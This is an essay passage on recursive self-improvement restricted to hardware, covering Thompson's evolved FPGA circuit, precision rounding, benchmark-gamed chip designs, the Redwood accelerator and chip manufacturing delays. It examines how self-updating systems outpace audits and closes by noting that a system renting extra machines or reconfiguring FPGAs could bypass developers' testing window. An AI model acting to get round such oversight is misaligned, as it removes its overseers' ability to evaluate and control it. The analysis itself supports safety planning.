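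Buying a faster machine has a different effect from buying more machines. *Infrathon* compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long. On operator tasks, which concern single operations, the short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's performance, but long runs were more effective on whole modules and systems. To predict the effect of a faster chip, the developer should give one copy of the program more time rather than run several copies.

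More computing doesn't help with everything. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on questions of judgement, such as what to do next in a research project. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from the lowest to the highest reasoning budget, the 95% confidence interval for its change in accuracy ran from −3.2 to +2.8 points. Another model, Luna, did improve on the research questions, from 43.8% to 54.5%. If poor judgement is what limits an improver, a faster chip may only let it make the same poor choices sooner.

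Advance testing becomes impractical for very large speed-ups. To learn what Hall's machine would do in a day, a developer would have to run the old machine for almost three years. Extrapolating from shorter runs is risky, because abilities can appear late. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million.

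### Systems that learn while they run

A system that updates its parameters or memory as it works is changing more than its hardware, even if nobody edits its code. A faster machine gives it more experience per day, and so more changes per day. At ten times the speed, AIDE²'s eight-day run would take about 19 hours, if grading sped up as well. An evaluator who needs a week or two for each audit would fall behind ten times as fast. Hall's example of a lifetime's work in two weeks includes a lifetime's learning, so the mind would change during those two weeks.

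The developer could run the learner on the old machine for ten days to see what it would become in one day on a new machine that is ten times faster. This works for a system that learns from a fixed file of examples, because it will see the same examples in the same order on either machine. It doesn't work well for a system that learns from its users, because they type at the same speed whichever machine it runs on. On the faster machine, the system will have more time to think about each message and may learn different things from it.

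OpenAI's Jalapeño chip would speed up some kinds of learning more than others. It is not designed for training new models (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026), so it wouldn't directly speed up parameter updates. But it was built to produce text faster, which is all an agent has to do to write notes in its memory.

The developer can restore the restriction by freezing the system's memory and parameters between scheduled updates. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an automatic guarantee can persist only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and calls such systems narrow. A program that gives the same answers on new hardware meets this condition, so a guarantee about those answers still holds. "Narrow" is a misleading label, though, because a frozen language model can still answer as wide a range of questions as before.

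### Circuits that contain the algorithm

The restriction also assumes a clear line between a program and the machine that runs it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports an experiment in which there was no such line. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose connections and logic can be changed after manufacture. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells, with no clock and no outside components.

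A string of 1,800 bits set the configuration of the 100 cells. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the real chip, fed it ten bursts of tone and scored how well its output voltage separated the two tones. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with mutated and recombined copies of high-scoring strings. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant five volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By about generation 4,100, after two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

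The circuit began with no ability and acquired a skill, although no software ran on the chip and the silicon stayed the same. So if "hardware" includes how gates are connected, a hardware-only rule excludes very little. The coding agent could leave its own code untouched, build a better model into a circuit and send its questions there. The rule has to refer to function and allow a new machine only if it carries out the same instructions with the same results.

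That condition is harder to check than it sounds. Only 32 of Thompson's cells mattered to the final circuit, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which an ordinary logic diagram leaves out. When he loaded the best circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it evolved, but made mistakes when he warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. A check of the logic alone would have missed all this, so the developer of a machine-designed chip should test several copies across the temperatures and voltages expected in use.

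Ordinary AI chips can also change a program's behaviour by rounding numbers. Chips often gain speed by storing numbers with fewer bits, which makes them less precise. Suppose a language model is choosing between two next words that score 8.31 and 8.29. A chip that rounds scores to the nearest quarter gives both of them 8.25, so the model may pick the lower-scoring word, which can change everything it writes afterwards. A change of hardware can therefore make the model in use slightly different even though its stored parameters stay the same.

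Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists circuits in Jalapeño for 4-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and OpenAI's speed test of the DeepSeek R1 model used a 4-bit format. In that test, a whole request took 1.65 seconds, compared with 5.99 seconds on a rival system. The published results cover speed and power, not accuracy. After changing the precision, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same tasks and check whether the new one does worse, as with any other new version.

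### Hardware chosen by a benchmark

Checking that a new machine gives the same answers as the old one doesn't show how good those answers are. If nobody knows how well the coding agent answers medical questions, they still won't know after it moves to a faster chip. An equivalence check only lets the developer apply what they already believed about the system to the new machine, including any mistakes.

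The proxy problem also arises if the system selects its hardware by a score. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026), agents search for the chip design that performs a fixed set of matrix multiplications fastest, within limits on the chip's area and perimeter. Each multiplication counts in proportion to the processor time it takes. *ArchAgent* (2026) uses Google's AlphaEvolve to invent rules for managing a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and scores these rules mainly by how many instructions a simulated processor completes per cycle.

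A chip selected this way can be fast on the benchmark and slow elsewhere. Suppose a new design halves the time for operations that make up 90% of the benchmark's weight and triples it for the other 10%. Its average time ratio is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75, so the chip appears to take 25% less time. If the workload later shifts so that each group has half the weight, the ratio becomes 1.75 and the new chip takes 75% longer than the old one. A program with a fixed amount of computation would only take longer to finish, but one that searches until a deadline would give worse answers.

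Simulated and projected speeds may also differ from the speed of a finished chip. In August 2026 the company Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models. According to *Redwood* (2026), two people wrote the specification, and an AI system produced and verified the rest of the design in under two weeks. Redwood so far exists only on an FPGA. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the FPGA version's measured speed as 12.1 tokens per second on a small Qwen model, against 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. The company's claim that Redwood is 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson is based on a projected 49 tokens per second for a chip that nobody has made yet.

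Redwood also provides a small example of a hardware-only loop. Architect Labs ran a Qwen model on the accelerator and used it to look for improvements to its own operations, and it found several for timing and kernels. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy's distinction partly supports the phrase, since he would count a system that engineers a faster kind of memory but not one that just buys more of the same. Yet the Qwen model would only be faster at designing chips on the improved hardware, not better at it. In a swap test between the old and new set-ups, the improver would be the same program on both sides. The two should tie if each gets the same number of computing steps, but the faster one could win if each gets the same number of hours.

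### More time for testing

New chips take much longer to make than new code. Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the manufacturer. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the team's first hires. The chip must still be manufactured and tested further after tape-out, and in August OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of the year. AIDE², by comparison, averaged almost one accepted rewrite a day.

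The delay gives the developer time to test in advance. While the factory makes a chip that is ten times as fast, the developer can run the unchanged program for ten times as long on existing machines. A full evaluation of one or two weeks, or even METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic, would fit between two generations of chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies the opposite restriction, in which the hardware stays fixed and AI systems improve only the software. The research organisation argues that this could be especially fast because manufacturing doesn't limit it. If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, they might produce dramatically better systems within months on the same computers. Limited computing power for experiments and large training runs that can take months would slow the process, but Forethought expects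 that researchers could find ways around both. A system that could change only its hardware would have to wait for manufacturing in every generation.

AI is already shortening the design stage. Tom's Hardware reports that AI-assisted designs improved one of Jalapeño's multiplier circuits by 56% over the human baseline and reduced the area of its matrix units by 10%. Google has used AI to arrange the circuit blocks on several generations of its chips. People still define the architecture in nearly all such projects. Claims about how much time AI saves need caution. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that the figures come from companies that sell the design tools or from their customers, and that they use different baselines.

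Even very fast design would not remove the delay while manufacture stays slow. Suppose design takes nine months, and manufacture and testing take six. If AI made design ten times as fast, the whole cycle would be only a little over twice as fast, falling from 15 months to 6.9.

The delay applies only to new chips. A system with money can rent ten times as many existing machines in an afternoon, and on tasks that split into independent attempts this may help as much as a faster chip. FPGAs can also be reconfigured without manufacturing a new chip, and Architect Labs says it can verify a changed specification and load the new version of Redwood in under 48 hours. A developer relying on the delay for time to run tests would therefore also have to limit how many machines the system can rent and which programmable chips it can reconfigure.
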